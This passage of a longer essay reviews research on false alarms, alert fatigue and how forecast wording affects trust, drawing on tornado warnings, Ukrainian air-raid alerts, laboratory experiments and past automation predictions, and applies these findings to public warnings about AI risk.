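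It is odd that, in the same survey, the actual record predicted people's behaviour but not their opinions. People may learn from false alarms without being able to say how many there were. Alternatively, the 17 places may have differed in some other way that affected behaviour.

Trainor and colleagues cite earlier studies of hurricanes, floods and wildfires, most of which found that false alarms made little difference to later decisions. Lim and colleagues mention two other studies, both about tornadoes. In one, Lindell and others found that people with more experience of false alarms were very slightly less likely to expect to take shelter at once, but the difference could easily be chance. In the other, Paul and others found that residents of an area with frequent false alarms had been slow to respond before the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri.

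This work makes a modest cry-wolf effect for tornado warnings plausible, though the evidence that perceived errors reduce trust is stronger than the evidence that actual errors change behaviour. None of it shows people ceasing to respond altogether. Many Americans still go to the basement even though about 75 per cent of tornado warnings are false alarms.

### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

The tornado surveys all rely on what people say, whereas Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, could observe what people did. After the invasion of February 2022, two Ukrainian companies built an app called Air Alert with government support. It told users only where an air-raid alert had begun and when it ended, as a siren does. Other apps, social media and the sirens carried the same alerts.

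*Public Messaging during Conflict* (Wright, 2023) describes how the team combined alert times with anonymous location data that phones share with ordinary apps. The data covered 17 million devices, or about 60 per cent of the connected population, and more than 3,000 alerts between March and September 2022. For each alert, the team measured how far phones moved each minute, from ten minutes before the alert to thirty minutes after. Movement was steady beforehand and rose sharply after the alert, so people were responding to it rather than already fleeing.

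The response weakened as the war went on. It was strong from March through June and much smaller from July to September. It fell more steeply in cities than in the countryside.

Van Dijcke and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline. One was that people had found better ways to shelter, such as going down to a cellar instead of running to a shelter some streets away, which would make the decline harmless. Phones also record altitude, and in the first months they moved downwards after an alert, but by the last period this movement had almost disappeared. Other people might have been following the "rule of two walls", the official advice to stay indoors with at least two walls between themselves and the street. To check this, the team looked only at phones at least 100 metres from home and at phones already on the move, whose owners were less able to shelter that way. The decline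 among them was almost identical.

The team next tested whether the cry-wolf effect explained the decline. If people had stopped responding because so many alerts were false, the response should have declined less in places where attacks more often followed alerts. The team calculated the local false alarm rate for the 14 days before each alert and split the alerts at the median rate. The response declined by about the same amount in both halves, and using 7 or 3 days instead made no difference.

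To test the remaining explanation, alert fatigue, Van Dijcke and colleagues calculated for each alert how long people in the area had spent under alerts in the preceding 21 days. In March and April, people who had spent a long time under alerts responded as strongly as those who had not. Later in the war, both groups responded less, but the decline was larger among people who had spent more hours under alerts. This is the best field evidence that people can tire of warnings even where the warnings are no less accurate.

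However, the evidence for fatigue is weaker than the evidence of decline. Van Dijcke and colleagues call the extra decline among the heavily exposed "marginally greater" in their discussion, and much of the case for fatigue rests on ruling out other explanations. Their test may also have missed a cry-wolf effect, because alerts covered whole regions. Even when an attack followed, most people who had taken cover were unharmed and far from any explosion. If people judged alerts by whether anything landed near them, nearly every alert was a false alarm for nearly everyone, and comparing regions with more and fewer attacks would not reveal much. Someone who has learned that a single alert poses little personal risk is not necessarily tired of alerts. The researchers mention growing used to danger as another name for what they found.

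The decline in response probably led to more deaths. Van Dijcke and colleagues used the link between movement and casualties in the early months to estimate that the response to alerts prevented 1,617 civilian casualties, compared with a case in which nobody moved. That is 45 per cent of the casualties recorded, or about 31 per cent of those that would otherwise have occurred. If people would have taken some shelter without any alert, the estimate falls to 1,269, or 35 per cent of those recorded. If people had kept responding as strongly as in the first months, a further 8 to 15 per cent of recorded casualties might not have occurred. All these figures assume that moving reduced casualties in the early months, and that its effect stayed the same when the fighting changed.

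This fatigue seems to be reversible. On several days the government added nationwide warnings, based on credible intelligence, of Russian operations around public occasions such as Victory Day and Independence Day. Van Dijcke and colleagues write in their overview that people's response to local alerts nearly doubled on those days, but their detailed results show an increase of about 50 per cent over similar alerts in the same period. The general response was already falling when the extra warnings came, so people who had begun to ignore alerts could still act on one when they had a specific reason to believe it. But the warnings were not randomly assigned, and people may have behaved differently on those days because they knew the dates were dangerous.

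People further from the fighting also responded less. Within the same alert region, where the authorities used the same threshold for an alert, phone users 275 kilometres further from the front line responded about half as strongly. Van Dijcke and colleagues take this as a sign that people act when a danger feels close, and suggest that messages could have some of the same effect. By the last period, even people close to the front were responding less.

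Tornado forecasters have pursued better forecasts, but the Ukrainian results imply a different remedy. If the number and length of alerts wear people out, better forecasts alone will not get them to respond again. The authorities would need to shorten the alerts, narrow the area they cover or explain why a particular alert deserves attention.

### How far these results apply to AI warnings

A tornado warning or an air-raid alert covers one area for the next few minutes or hours, and people there soon learn whether anything happened. They may receive a dozen warnings in five years, or several in a day. AI warnings are not tied to a place and often have no date, and many warnings of catastrophe will not be confirmed or disproved for years.

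Tornadoes strike every year, so people know the danger is real even after ten false alarms. This may be why a false alarm ratio of 75 per cent does so little damage to trust in the warnings. The public has no comparable experience of an AI catastrophe, so its trust could be more fragile than the tornado studies suggest. Its trust could also be less sensitive to false alarms, because a warning about something that could still happen has not yet been proved wrong.

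Tornado warnings and AI warnings also come from different kinds of sources. One agency issues every US tornado warning, so it makes sense for people to hold its past errors against it. AI warnings come from company executives, academics, campaigners and politicians, who often disagree. No study of a single agency can show whether people who heard an executive's failed forecast about jobs will hold it against a researcher who warns about loss of control. The two kinds of warning also call for different responses. A family can shelter from a tornado for half an hour with almost no disruption, whereas a person who believes an AI warning can do little alone beyond supporting measures that may heavily burden other people.

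Alert fatigue may apply to AI warnings more readily than the cry-wolf effect, because it does not require a warning to have failed. People who hear the same unresolved warning about AI every week could stop paying attention long before anyone can tell whether it was right. However, the Ukrainian alerts were much more frequent and demanded immediate action, so they are only weak evidence that AI warnings would cause the same fatigue.

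A 1990 earthquake prediction is closer to the AI case than any tornado warning, because it came from an individual and concerned a disaster that nobody alive had seen. Iben Browning, a self-described climatologist, predicted a 50% chance of a major earthquake around 3 December in the New Madrid seismic zone, in the central United States. The zone had last produced very large earthquakes in 1811 and 1812. Some residents prepared and some panicked, and the day passed without an earthquake.

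The sociologist John Farley surveyed people in the region four times, before and after the predicted date. According to the Southeast Missourian (1998), he had found that residents were not very worried about a major earthquake and remembered the prediction as one that had not come true. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas entry *December 3, 1990* nevertheless credits Browning with making the region more aware of earthquakes and better prepared for them. Both accounts can be true, since a household that strapped down its water heater in 1990 would still have been safer eight years later, even if its members had stopped thinking about earthquakes. The residents' calm in 1998 also doesn't prove that the failed prediction had made them complacent, because most people worry little about a disaster that last struck their region nearly two centuries ago.

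## How the wording of a forecast changes the loss of trust

Iben Browning gave a 50 per cent chance of an earthquake in December 1990, but people in the region remembered it as a prediction that had not come true. That case alone cannot show whether different wording would have left a better memory. To test the effect of wording, psychologists and economists give people the same forecasts in different words, reveal what happened, and measure how far they still trust or follow the forecaster. Because the experimenters decide at random who reads which version, the local differences that complicated the tornado studies cannot explain the results.

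### Advice about icy roads

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked participants to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), had described the experiment in detail. The results cover 354 psychology students, who each made 60 decisions. Salting cost $1,000 from an imaginary budget, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. Under the cost-loss rule, salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above 20 per cent.

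Everyone saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. Most also saw a computer program's advice on whether to salt. The experimenters varied the program's warning threshold between groups, which changed how often its advice to salt was a false alarm.

| Program advised salting at | Nights with advice to salt | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights missed | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
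| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 of 18 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 of 18 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 of 18 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 of 18 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1 means that people matched the program's advice no more often than a comparison group who never saw it.

Researchers cite this experiment both for and against the cry-wolf effect, and it gives each side some support. When 68 per cent of the advice to salt was false, people followed it less often and trusted the forecasts less than when 64 per cent was false. Reducing the share further, to 60 per cent, made no measurable difference. With the fewest false alarms, compliance fell to the level of people who had no advice. LeClerc suspects that missed events caused this, since the program failed to warn of 11 of the 18 freezing nights.

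The drop at the top of the table may be a reaction to poor advice rather than a cry-wolf effect. The program advised salting at a 10 per cent chance of freezing, although salting paid only above 20 per cent. Participants could see the forecast temperature, so a student who left the roads unsalted at a forecast of 37°F may have been using common sense. The range of ratios is also narrow, because no night had more than a 51 per cent chance of freezing, so advice to salt could not be right very often. No group saw a false-alarm rate near the 95 per cent that warnings of 5 per cent dangers produce.

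Adding the probability of freezing to the advice had more effect than changing the threshold. Half of the advised students saw this probability. Among those whose program used the 20 per cent threshold, seeing it raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20. It also cut the expected cost of their decisions from about $1,050 a night to $991, closing nearly half of the gap to the best possible result of $920. Raising the threshold to 30 per cent without giving the probability had no significant effect on compliance, cost or trust.

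### A recommendation, a probability or both

The road-salting students always had the program's advice, so their results cannot show how well a probability forecast works without it. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) tested this with a simpler game. In each of 100 rounds, a player could either pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. The chance of loss varied from round to round and averaged 50 per cent. The tokens were worth real money, and players took home about $17 on average, including $5 for turning up.

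For half of the players, the fixed cost was 75 tokens. With no forecast, their best policy was to take the risk every time, because the average loss was only 50. A forecast was useful to them mainly when the chance of a loss rose above 75 per cent and paying became the better choice. Some players saw the chance of a loss, some only a recommendation, some both and some neither.

| Forecast | Paid when paying was best | Took the risk when that was best |
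|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 77% |
| Recommendation | 62% | 86% |
| Probability | 88% | 81% |
| Both | 82% | 83% |

A recommendation alone worked best when it matched what people would have done anyway. When the recommendation was to pay, they refused more than a third of the time. A probability alone did worse in the first case and better in the second, and combining the two came close to the better result in both.

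Bolton and Katok attribute the refusals to a loss of credibility. A player who no longer believes the forecast falls back on the default, so errors mainly weaken advice that goes against the default. By their estimates, each earlier error cut the odds that a player would follow advice to depart from the default by about 9 per cent if the forecast gave only a recommendation, and by about 5 per cent if it included a probability. A recommendation sounds certain, so an error makes it look wrong, whereas a player who has read "80 per cent" knows to expect one such forecast in five to fail.

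The default need not be the risky choice. For the other half of the players, the cost was only 25 tokens, so paying was their default, and it was advice to stop paying that lost trust. Companies are building advanced AI now, so a call to halt asks them to abandon their default. On this evidence, past errors would reduce trust in such a call more than in a call to continue.

Bolton and Katok count every wrong forecast as an error, whether it was a false alarm or a missed event. If the chances were spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, as their benchmark figures imply, about nine in ten errors in the 75-token game were missed events, in which players took a loss after being advised to take the risk. In the 25-token game, about nine in ten were false alarms, in which players paid for protection needlessly, but the advice they became less willing to follow was advice to take the risk. Neither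 version isolates the case in Aesop's fable, where needless alarms make people stop protecting themselves. The game does show that errors of some kind make people less willing to follow unwelcome advice, and that giving a probability slows this decline.

Explaining the reasoning behind a recommendation helped less than showing the probability. In a further experiment with 118 students, Bolton and Katok told some of them how the recommendation followed from the cost and the expected loss. The explanation weakened the cry-wolf effect a little but, unlike showing the probability, did not significantly change how often people followed the advice.

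### Changing a forecast before the event

Forecasters commonly believe that changing a forecast loses more trust than standing by it. *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020) illustrates this belief with a case from western Washington State. On a Wednesday in October 2016, forecasters there warned of historic winds that Saturday. By late Friday the danger was receding, but they did not immediately downgrade the warning. The extreme winds never came, and critics across the country called the forecast a gross exaggeration.

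Three experiments tested the belief with about 680 students, who advised schools on whether to close for snow. Each student saw a forecast on Monday and another on Tuesday for Wednesday's snow, then learned how much had fallen. Tuesday's forecast either repeated Monday's or differed from it, usually by two inches. Whether or not it had changed, Tuesday's forecast was either exactly right or wrong by two inches.

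Revising a forecast reduced trust, but being wrong reduced it more in all three experiments. In the first, revised forecasts that proved right scored 3.25 on a six-point scale, against 2.96 for unchanged forecasts that proved wrong. The scores were 3.29 and 3.10 in the second experiment, and 3.21 and 3.11 in the third, where the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

People also seemed to understand that a revised forecast should count for more than the earlier one. An extra inch in Tuesday's forecast raised their own estimates by about 0.8 inches, while an extra inch in Monday's raised them by roughly 0.1. They also took a change in the forecast as a sign of doubt. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was 4 inches, below the 6 inches that called for closure, 9 per cent advised closing if Monday's forecast had been the same and 23 per cent if it had been different.

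Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust*, repeated the task with 398 students and more realistic forecasts, adapted from those for a storm that hit the eastern United States in February 2017. Some revisions were as large as 8 inches. This time, revisions slightly increased trust, the opposite of what the experimenters had predicted. Each extra inch of revision lowered the odds of a worse trust rating by 7 to 8 per cent, whereas each inch of error raised them by about 15 per cent. Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that revisions alerted people to the uncertainty and made them decide more cautiously. All the forecasts came from one storm, though, so the result might not hold for others.

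Half of the students in the later experiment also saw the chance of 6 inches or more of snow. They trusted the forecasts more, and errors reduced their trust less. An inch of error raised the odds of a worse rating by 13 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for students who saw only the expected depth. The experimenters had adjusted the probabilities to be roughly calibrated. In the first of the 2020 experiments, heavy snow fell half the time whatever the stated chance, and adding the probabilities had no effect on trust. The benefit of giving a probability may therefore depend on whether it is reliable.

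Both papers are about revised predictions, and people may be less forgiving of revised instructions. Burgeno and Joslyn mention a study of African American residents of New Orleans that linked conflicting evacuation orders before Hurricane Katrina to failures to evacuate. A researcher who lowers an estimate of AI risk from 20 to 10 per cent is in much the same position as the snow forecaster, but these experiments give little guidance on how the public would react to a campaigner who demanded a halt to development and then withdrew the demand.

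### When the "unlikely" happens

People who say an AI catastrophe is unlikely also risk their credibility. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark studied forecasters who call an event unlikely. In their first online experiment, 291 people read that a volcano was erupting and that an expert had estimated how likely the lava was to reach a certain distance. Depending on the group, the expert called this "unlikely", gave it a "20% likelihood", or used both, in either order. Participants rated the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness, learned that the lava had gone that far, and rated the expert again.

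Every version of the forecast lost credibility. The version with only the word "unlikely" lost the most, and the version with only the number lost the least. Adding the number in brackets after "unlikely" did little to reduce the loss. When the number came before the word, people judged the forecast less incorrect than when it used the word alone, although both orders give the same information.

Jenkins and colleagues think the reason is that "unlikely" directs attention to the event not happening. In earlier research, people saw a chart of possible distances and then completed sentences such as "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". They tended to choose a distance greater than any on the chart. So when an expert says "unlikely" and means one chance in five, the audience may think the event will never happen.

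A second experiment, about floods and forest fires, again found that forecasts using a word lost more trust than those using a number. It also found that a range of 10 to 30 per cent did as well as a single figure of 20 per cent. A third experiment found no difference between wide and narrow ranges. These results are useful for anyone who cannot honestly give a single figure, which includes most people making forecasts about AI.

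These experiments, however, concern missed events, where the expert had played down the danger. An earlier paper by the same team, *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty* (2017), includes a case closer to a false alarm, in which the expert calls an event likely and it does not happen. Jenkins and colleagues report that words and numbers did equally well in that case. If their explanation is correct, the word "unlikely" should even have an advantage when the event does not happen, because the outcome matches what people heard. Someone who warns of a small risk that never materialises may therefore have less need to give a number than a sceptic who dismisses a danger that then occurs.

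The choice of words also had little effect on what people decided to do, so wording that protects an expert's reputation will not necessarily change behaviour. In the volcano story, format made no difference to how willing people were to evacuate a threatened city when the same expert gave the same forecast two years later. In the other two experiments, it had no overall effect on how much people would pay for insurance.

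### Whether a small number moves anyone to act

Campaigners can object that careful percentages may hedge a warning so well that nobody acts on it. A second road-salting experiment in LeClerc's dissertation supports this objection. On one night out of 60, the temperature might fall to 0°F or below. A special salt for that night cost $2,000, and going without it cost $12,000 if the temperature fell that far, so the salt was worth buying if the chance was about 17 per cent or more. Different groups faced a chance of 10, 17, 24 or 31 per cent.

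Of the 286 students, 55 per cent of those who saw only the forecast temperature bought the special salt, compared with 19 per cent of those who also saw the probability. Others saw an odds ratio, which compared the odds of a plunge that night with the odds on a typical winter night, and 70 per cent of them bought it. The gap between the first two groups was widest when the chance was 31 per cent, nearly twice the level that justified the expense. Of the students who saw that figure, 29 per cent protected the roads, compared with 83 per cent of those who saw just a forecast of 2°F.

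The students who were given probabilities gave the forecasts the highest trust ratings of the three groups. They believed the number and felt reassured by it when they should have acted.

This seems to contradict Bolton and Katok, whose players responded better to probabilities than to recommendations. The size of the numbers probably explains the difference. In the 75-token game, a player needed to pay only when the chance of a loss was above 75 per cent, and a figure that high looks alarming by itself. A chance of 24 per cent looks like good news unless the reader compares it with the stakes. Two studies that Jenkins and colleagues cite fit this pattern. Doyle and colleagues found that more people recommended evacuating a volcanic area when they read numerical ranges, some as high as 73 to 83 per cent, than when they read words. Peters and colleagues found that people were more willing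 to take a drug when they saw the chances of side effects, all 14 per cent or less, as numbers.

Many warnings of AI catastrophe give fairly low probabilities. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent within a decade is terrifying given what it refers to, but the number alone looks like a low chance of rain. The laboratory evidence therefore gives campaigners some reason to avoid percentages, even though percentages help to preserve trust.

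Odds ratios are a poor solution. They prompted people to act, even when acting was wasteful. When the chance was only 10 per cent, 41 per cent of the students who saw an odds ratio bought the special salt. An odds ratio also needs a normal level of risk for comparison. LeClerc took that from about a century of Washington State temperatures, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes.

Giving the probability together with advice looks more promising. In LeClerc's experiment on false alarms, where most of the chances were also below 50 per cent, students followed the advice more when they could see the probability beside it. The students facing the plunge to 0°F had no advice, so nobody told them that a 17 per cent chance was enough to justify acting. No one has tested whether telling them so would have offset the effect of such a low number. An AI warning of this kind would state the chance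 of harm, the precaution, and why a chance of that size justifies the precaution. This would give the audience something to dispute, but also a reason to act even when the chance is only 5 per cent.

### From a few minutes of play to decades of warnings

Participants in these experiments learned within minutes, and often within seconds, whether a forecast had been right. The road-salting students could judge their program on 60 outcomes, and the students in the later snow experiment had 130. Someone who hears a warning of AI catastrophe may wait decades to learn whether it was right. Repeated forecasts let people in the laboratory learn that events given a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time, which they could not learn from a single warning.

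LeClerc collected some evidence about forecasts that nobody can check soon. In a questionnaire on a weather blog, 784 readers saw projections of warming and sea-level rise, either as single figures or with ranges. Those who saw ranges trusted the projections slightly more, by about 0.2 points on a six-point scale. Admitting uncertainty can therefore earn a little trust before the outcome is known, at least among weather-blog readers.

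The volcano story is closer to a one-off warning than the games are, because a single expert spoke about a single disaster. But participants skipped two years with a click and lost no homes. After a real warning, fear, grief and the cost of a needless evacuation might outweigh the effect of the wording, or make people remember it more bitterly.

The forecasters in these tasks also had no reputation and nothing to gain. Burgeno and Joslyn point out that they measured only trust in the quality of a forecast, which people base on things like past performance, and not trust in the forecaster's intentions. If people suspect that an AI executive is exaggerating to attract investors, changing "will" to "has a 20 per cent chance of" may not reassure them.

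Random assignment supports the direction of the effects. Errors reduced trust in a bare instruction more than in one with a probability attached, and in the snow tasks revising a forecast was usually better than being wrong. But the sizes of the effects come from students playing for small sums, and there is no good reason to expect them to hold for a public argument that lasts thirty years.

Participants also judged the forecaster with the exact wording in front of them or minutes after reading it. Outside the laboratory, a percentage can get lost in headlines, retelling or memory, as Browning's did.

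## Past warnings about automation: predictions, outcomes and memory

The best-known automation warnings lost their qualifications as people repeated them, much as Browning's earthquake forecast did. Critics of AI warnings like to quote Keynes on technological unemployment, President Kennedy on automation and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton on radiologists. They usually leave out that Keynes called the problem temporary, that Kennedy thought a growing economy could absorb displaced workers, and that Hinton said his five-year forecast might take ten. Other warnings from the same periods were as wrong as the critics say.

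### The Luddites, 1811 to 1816

Between 1811 and 1816, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines that they thought threatened their livelihoods. *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's study of which jobs computers might take over, traces the riots partly to Parliament's repeal of a 1551 law that had banned gig mills, machines for finishing woollen cloth. The government sent 12,000 men against the rioters.

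The Luddites feared for their own trades, with good reason, and made no forecast about employment in general. Nineteenth-century machinery mostly replaced skilled craft workers and created jobs for people with less skill. In one American comparison that Frey and Osborne cite, a craft worker took 1,439 hours to make 144 shirts, while a factory needed 188 hours of work, divided among 230 people. As Beck rightly says, the textile industry soon employed more people than before, but a craftsman who had spent years learning to finish cloth gained little from new jobs that didn't require that skill.

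Some economists of the time did make general forecasts, which the economic historians Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth review in an article for the LSE Business Review. Thomas Mortimer believed that machines could put men out of work more or less permanently, while David Ricardo and John Stuart Mill conceded only that unemployment might rise for a while. Mokyr and his colleagues find little evidence of widespread, long-term unemployment. People complained instead about long hours and child labour in the fast-growing factories.

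The pessimists have a better case on wages, though estimates vary widely. Frey and Osborne cite one in which British real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850, another in which working-class living standards rose by less than 15 per cent between 1770 and 1870, and a third in which wages stagnated during the first half of the nineteenth century while output per worker grew. Mokyr and his colleagues say that, by many estimates, labourers waited more than a working lifetime for their pay to reflect their higher productivity.

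### Keynes, 1930

Keynes (1930) wrote *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* to counter pessimism after the Depression had begun. He wanted to persuade his readers that they were suffering from growing pains, not decline. He introduced "technological unemployment", the fear that Beck quotes, as a new disease, but began the next paragraph by calling it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment."

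Keynes predicted that by 2030 the standard of life in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high as in 1930. He also predicted that, if there were no major wars and no major increase in population, humanity would have solved the economic problem or be close to solving it. He suggested a fifteen-hour week to share out the little work that remained, since he thought most people would be unhappy with none at all. He worried much more about how people would fill their time than about how they would earn a living.

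Four years before 2030, Keynes looks right about income and wrong about leisure. Income per head in Britain and the United States is already within the range he predicted, despite a world war and a fourfold increase in the world's population. But nobody expects a fifteen-hour week by 2030, and most people have kept working and bought more. His guess about hours was reasonable at the time, because average working hours were falling. Akst notes in *Automation Anxiety* that they fell by a quarter over the first half of the twentieth century. Keynes had reasoned that people's basic needs might soon be met, though he allowed that their wish to outdo one another might be insatiable.

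Few of those who quote the essay mention any of this. Frey and Osborne open their study with Keynes's "frequently cited prediction of widespread technological unemployment" and leave out the sentence that calls it temporary. Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old fears about new technology, quotes him as saying, "We are being afflicted with a new disease, technological unemployment." The quotation joins the beginning and end of a longer sentence, and it appears in a passage about great thinkers who blamed machines for the Depression. Keynes did partly blame machines, but he also blamed interest rates that were too high. Others have read him more carefully. Akst keeps the word "temporary", and Keynes's biographer Skidelsky (2012), in *Labour's Paradise Lost*, points out that Keynes distinguished technological unemployment from unemployment caused by slumps.

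### The American scare, 1960 to 1966

The United States was in recession from April 1960 to February 1961. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, unemployment rose from 5.0 per cent in June 1959 to 7.1 per cent in May 1961, and many people blamed machines. Time's *The Automation Jobless* (1961) quotes the labour director of Illinois, who thought automation had put most of his state's 315,000 unemployed out of work. The magazine also reported that chemical companies had cut production jobs by 3 per cent since 1956 while output rose by 27 per cent, and that 50 people at the Census Bureau had just done tabulations that had required 4,100 in 1950.

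The article was more careful than its title. It acknowledged that nobody had yet separated the jobs lost to automation from those lost to the recession, and its main warning was conditional. Labour experts feared that the "hard core" of permanently unemployed people would keep growing "unless something is done by management, union and Government". Many businessmen thought that a healthy recovery would provide all the jobs the country needed, and over the next five years they were proved right.

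Kennedy's much-quoted remark about automation and full employment comes from *The President's News Conference* of 14 February 1962. A reporter mentioned a Labor Department estimate that machines replaced about 1.8 million workers a year and asked how urgent the problem was. Kennedy said the country needed 25,000 new jobs a week for ten years to employ both displaced workers and new entrants. The numbers were rough, since 1.8 million a year is about 35,000 a week even without new entrants. He went on, "If our economy is moving forward, we can absorb this 1,800,000", but said that industries such as coal and steel might have lasting unemployment. After that, he called full employment in an age of automation "the major domestic challenge, really, of the sixties".

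He had taken the same position as a candidate. In June 1960, in his *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy at the AFL-CIO Convention*, he told trade unionists that automation carried a "dark menace" of unemployment and poverty. He had seen miners in West Virginia who had lost their jobs to machines and could not feed their children. But he said such hardship was not inevitable. He proposed retraining, a national job-finding service and, above all, faster economic growth.

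Others made much bolder claims. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1950 that automatic machines would cause unemployment beside which "the depression of the thirties will seem a pleasant joke". A writer in Dissent's *Cybernation* asked how many millions of workers would lose their jobs. Time's 1965 feature *The Cybernated Generation* mentions "radical prophets" who expected that as little as 2 per cent of the workforce would one day have jobs.

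The most famous warning of the period came from the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, which wrote to President Johnson in March 1964. The American Interest describes the committee's 35 members as mostly left-wing intellectuals, activists and technologists. They argued that "cybernation", the combination of computers and self-regulating machines, had begun to break the link between jobs and incomes. Productivity had grown by more than 3.5 per cent a year for three years, and they told the president to expect even faster growth. They believed the economy would no longer need everyone's work, so they wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income.

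Some contemporaries were unimpressed by the committee. Life magazine in 1964 called its members "a group of far-out thinkers". A critic in The New York Review of Books observed that the committee cited continuing high unemployment as proof just as unemployment was falling below 5 per cent for the first time since 1957.

Herbert Simon, who had badly misjudged when a computer would first become chess champion, also expected that machines could do any human work within 20 years. Yet he dismissed "the bogeyman of automation". The economist Robert Heilbroner, a member of the Triple Revolution committee, argued that demand must eventually stop growing because families would run out of uses for rising incomes. Simon replied that people would think of reasonable ways to spend the money. He was right about jobs even though his forecast about machines was badly wrong, so predictions of what machines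 can do should be judged separately from predictions about employment.

### The commission's answer

Congress created a national commission in August 1964 in response to what the historian McGee, in *Confronting Automation*, calls an "automation panic". Its 14 members included the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell, the union leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson, the head of IBM. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought the government had appointed it to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". If so, it succeeded, though its report is less reassuring than its reputation suggests.

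In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission rejected both "complacency" and the idea that machines were about to make ordinary jobs obsolete. Output per hour of work had grown by about 3.2 per cent a year since 1947, up from 2 per cent in the previous 35 years. But much of the acceleration came from farming. In the rest of the private economy the rate had risen only from 2 to 2.5 per cent, which the commission did not consider a sharp break with the past.

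The commission explained unemployment with a simple sum. For the unemployment rate to stay level,

growth in output = growth in output per hour + growth in the labour force − fall in hours worked.

If output grows more slowly than this, unemployment rises. Between 1953 and 1960 output grew by only 2.4 per cent a year, and another 0.4 percentage points a year would have stopped unemployment rising. After 1960 output grew by slightly more than 4.5 per cent a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6 to 4.1 per cent by the end of 1965. Companies kept installing new machines throughout, so the machines could hardly explain both the rise and the fall in unemployment. The commission summed up its view as "technology eliminates jobs, not work".

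Its chairman, Howard Bowen, credited the tax cuts of 1964 with much of the improvement and expected the Vietnam War to reduce unemployment further. It did, and the rate eventually fell to 3.4 per cent. So the Triple Revolution committee was wrong about employment. Kennedy had said that growth would absorb the displaced workers, and it did.

The warning in Time is harder to judge. The labour experts said that permanent unemployment would grow unless somebody acted, and the government did act. But if the commission was right, the tax cut fixed a shortage of demand, and there was never a wave of technological unemployment to prevent. The tax cut's success doesn't show that the experts understood the cause of unemployment.

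### Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent, 2013

Interest in the subject revived after the financial crisis of 2008. Frey and Osborne estimated that about 47 per cent of US employment was "at risk" from computers. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model on those examples and used it, with data on the content of each job, to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. The 47 per cent is the share of workers in occupations that scored above 70 per cent.

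The 47 per cent figure describes the share of jobs that engineers might become able to automate. Frey and Osborne wrote that they could not capture all the factors behind an employer's decision to automate, and that they were counting the jobs at risk "should these technologies materialise". They suggested this might take a decade or two but set no deadline. They did not estimate how many jobs employers would cut or how many new ones would appear, so the figure is compatible with an unemployment rate of, say, 4 per cent.

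Many later accounts turned the estimate into a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would vanish by the 2030s. Even a critique by the American Action Forum, a US policy institute, describes the scores as the chance of an occupation "disappearing". More usefully, the critique points out that the model's results contradicted some of its own training examples. The researchers had marked restaurant servers as a job that computers could not take over, but the model gave servers a 94 per cent probability of automation. They had marked surveyors as automatable, but the model gave surveyors 38 per cent. Discrepancies this large mean the method cannot support a figure as precise as 47 per cent.

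Frey and Osborne predicted, among other things, that "legal writing and truck driving will soon be automated". AI systems now draft legal documents, but people still drive nearly all trucks. In 2018 the politician Andrew Yang went further and predicted that driverless vehicles would put a million truck drivers out of work within a few years, but this has not happened.

Sceptics of automation have also made bad forecasts about driving. Frey and Osborne recall that in 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane doubted that anyone could write the rules for turning left across oncoming traffic. Six years later Google announced that it had self-driving cars. A list of only failed warnings would leave out this error.

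### Hinton on radiologists, 2016

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, said on stage at a machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years. According to The New Republic, his next sentence was "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers that the two AI researchers sharing the stage did not object.

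Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton predicted that AI would outperform radiologists at diagnosis from images, a subject he knew well. His advice to hospitals about training depended on what else radiologists do, who is legally responsible for a diagnosis and how many scans doctors will order, and he had no special knowledge of these.

The advice was wrong. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active US radiologists has grown by about 10 per cent in ten years and that there is still a shortage. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* (Radiology Business) reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has expanded its radiology staff by 55 per cent since 2016. Training often takes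 five or six years, so if hospitals had stopped training radiologists in 2016, they would have begun to run short of new ones in the early 2020s, when demand for scans was rising fast.

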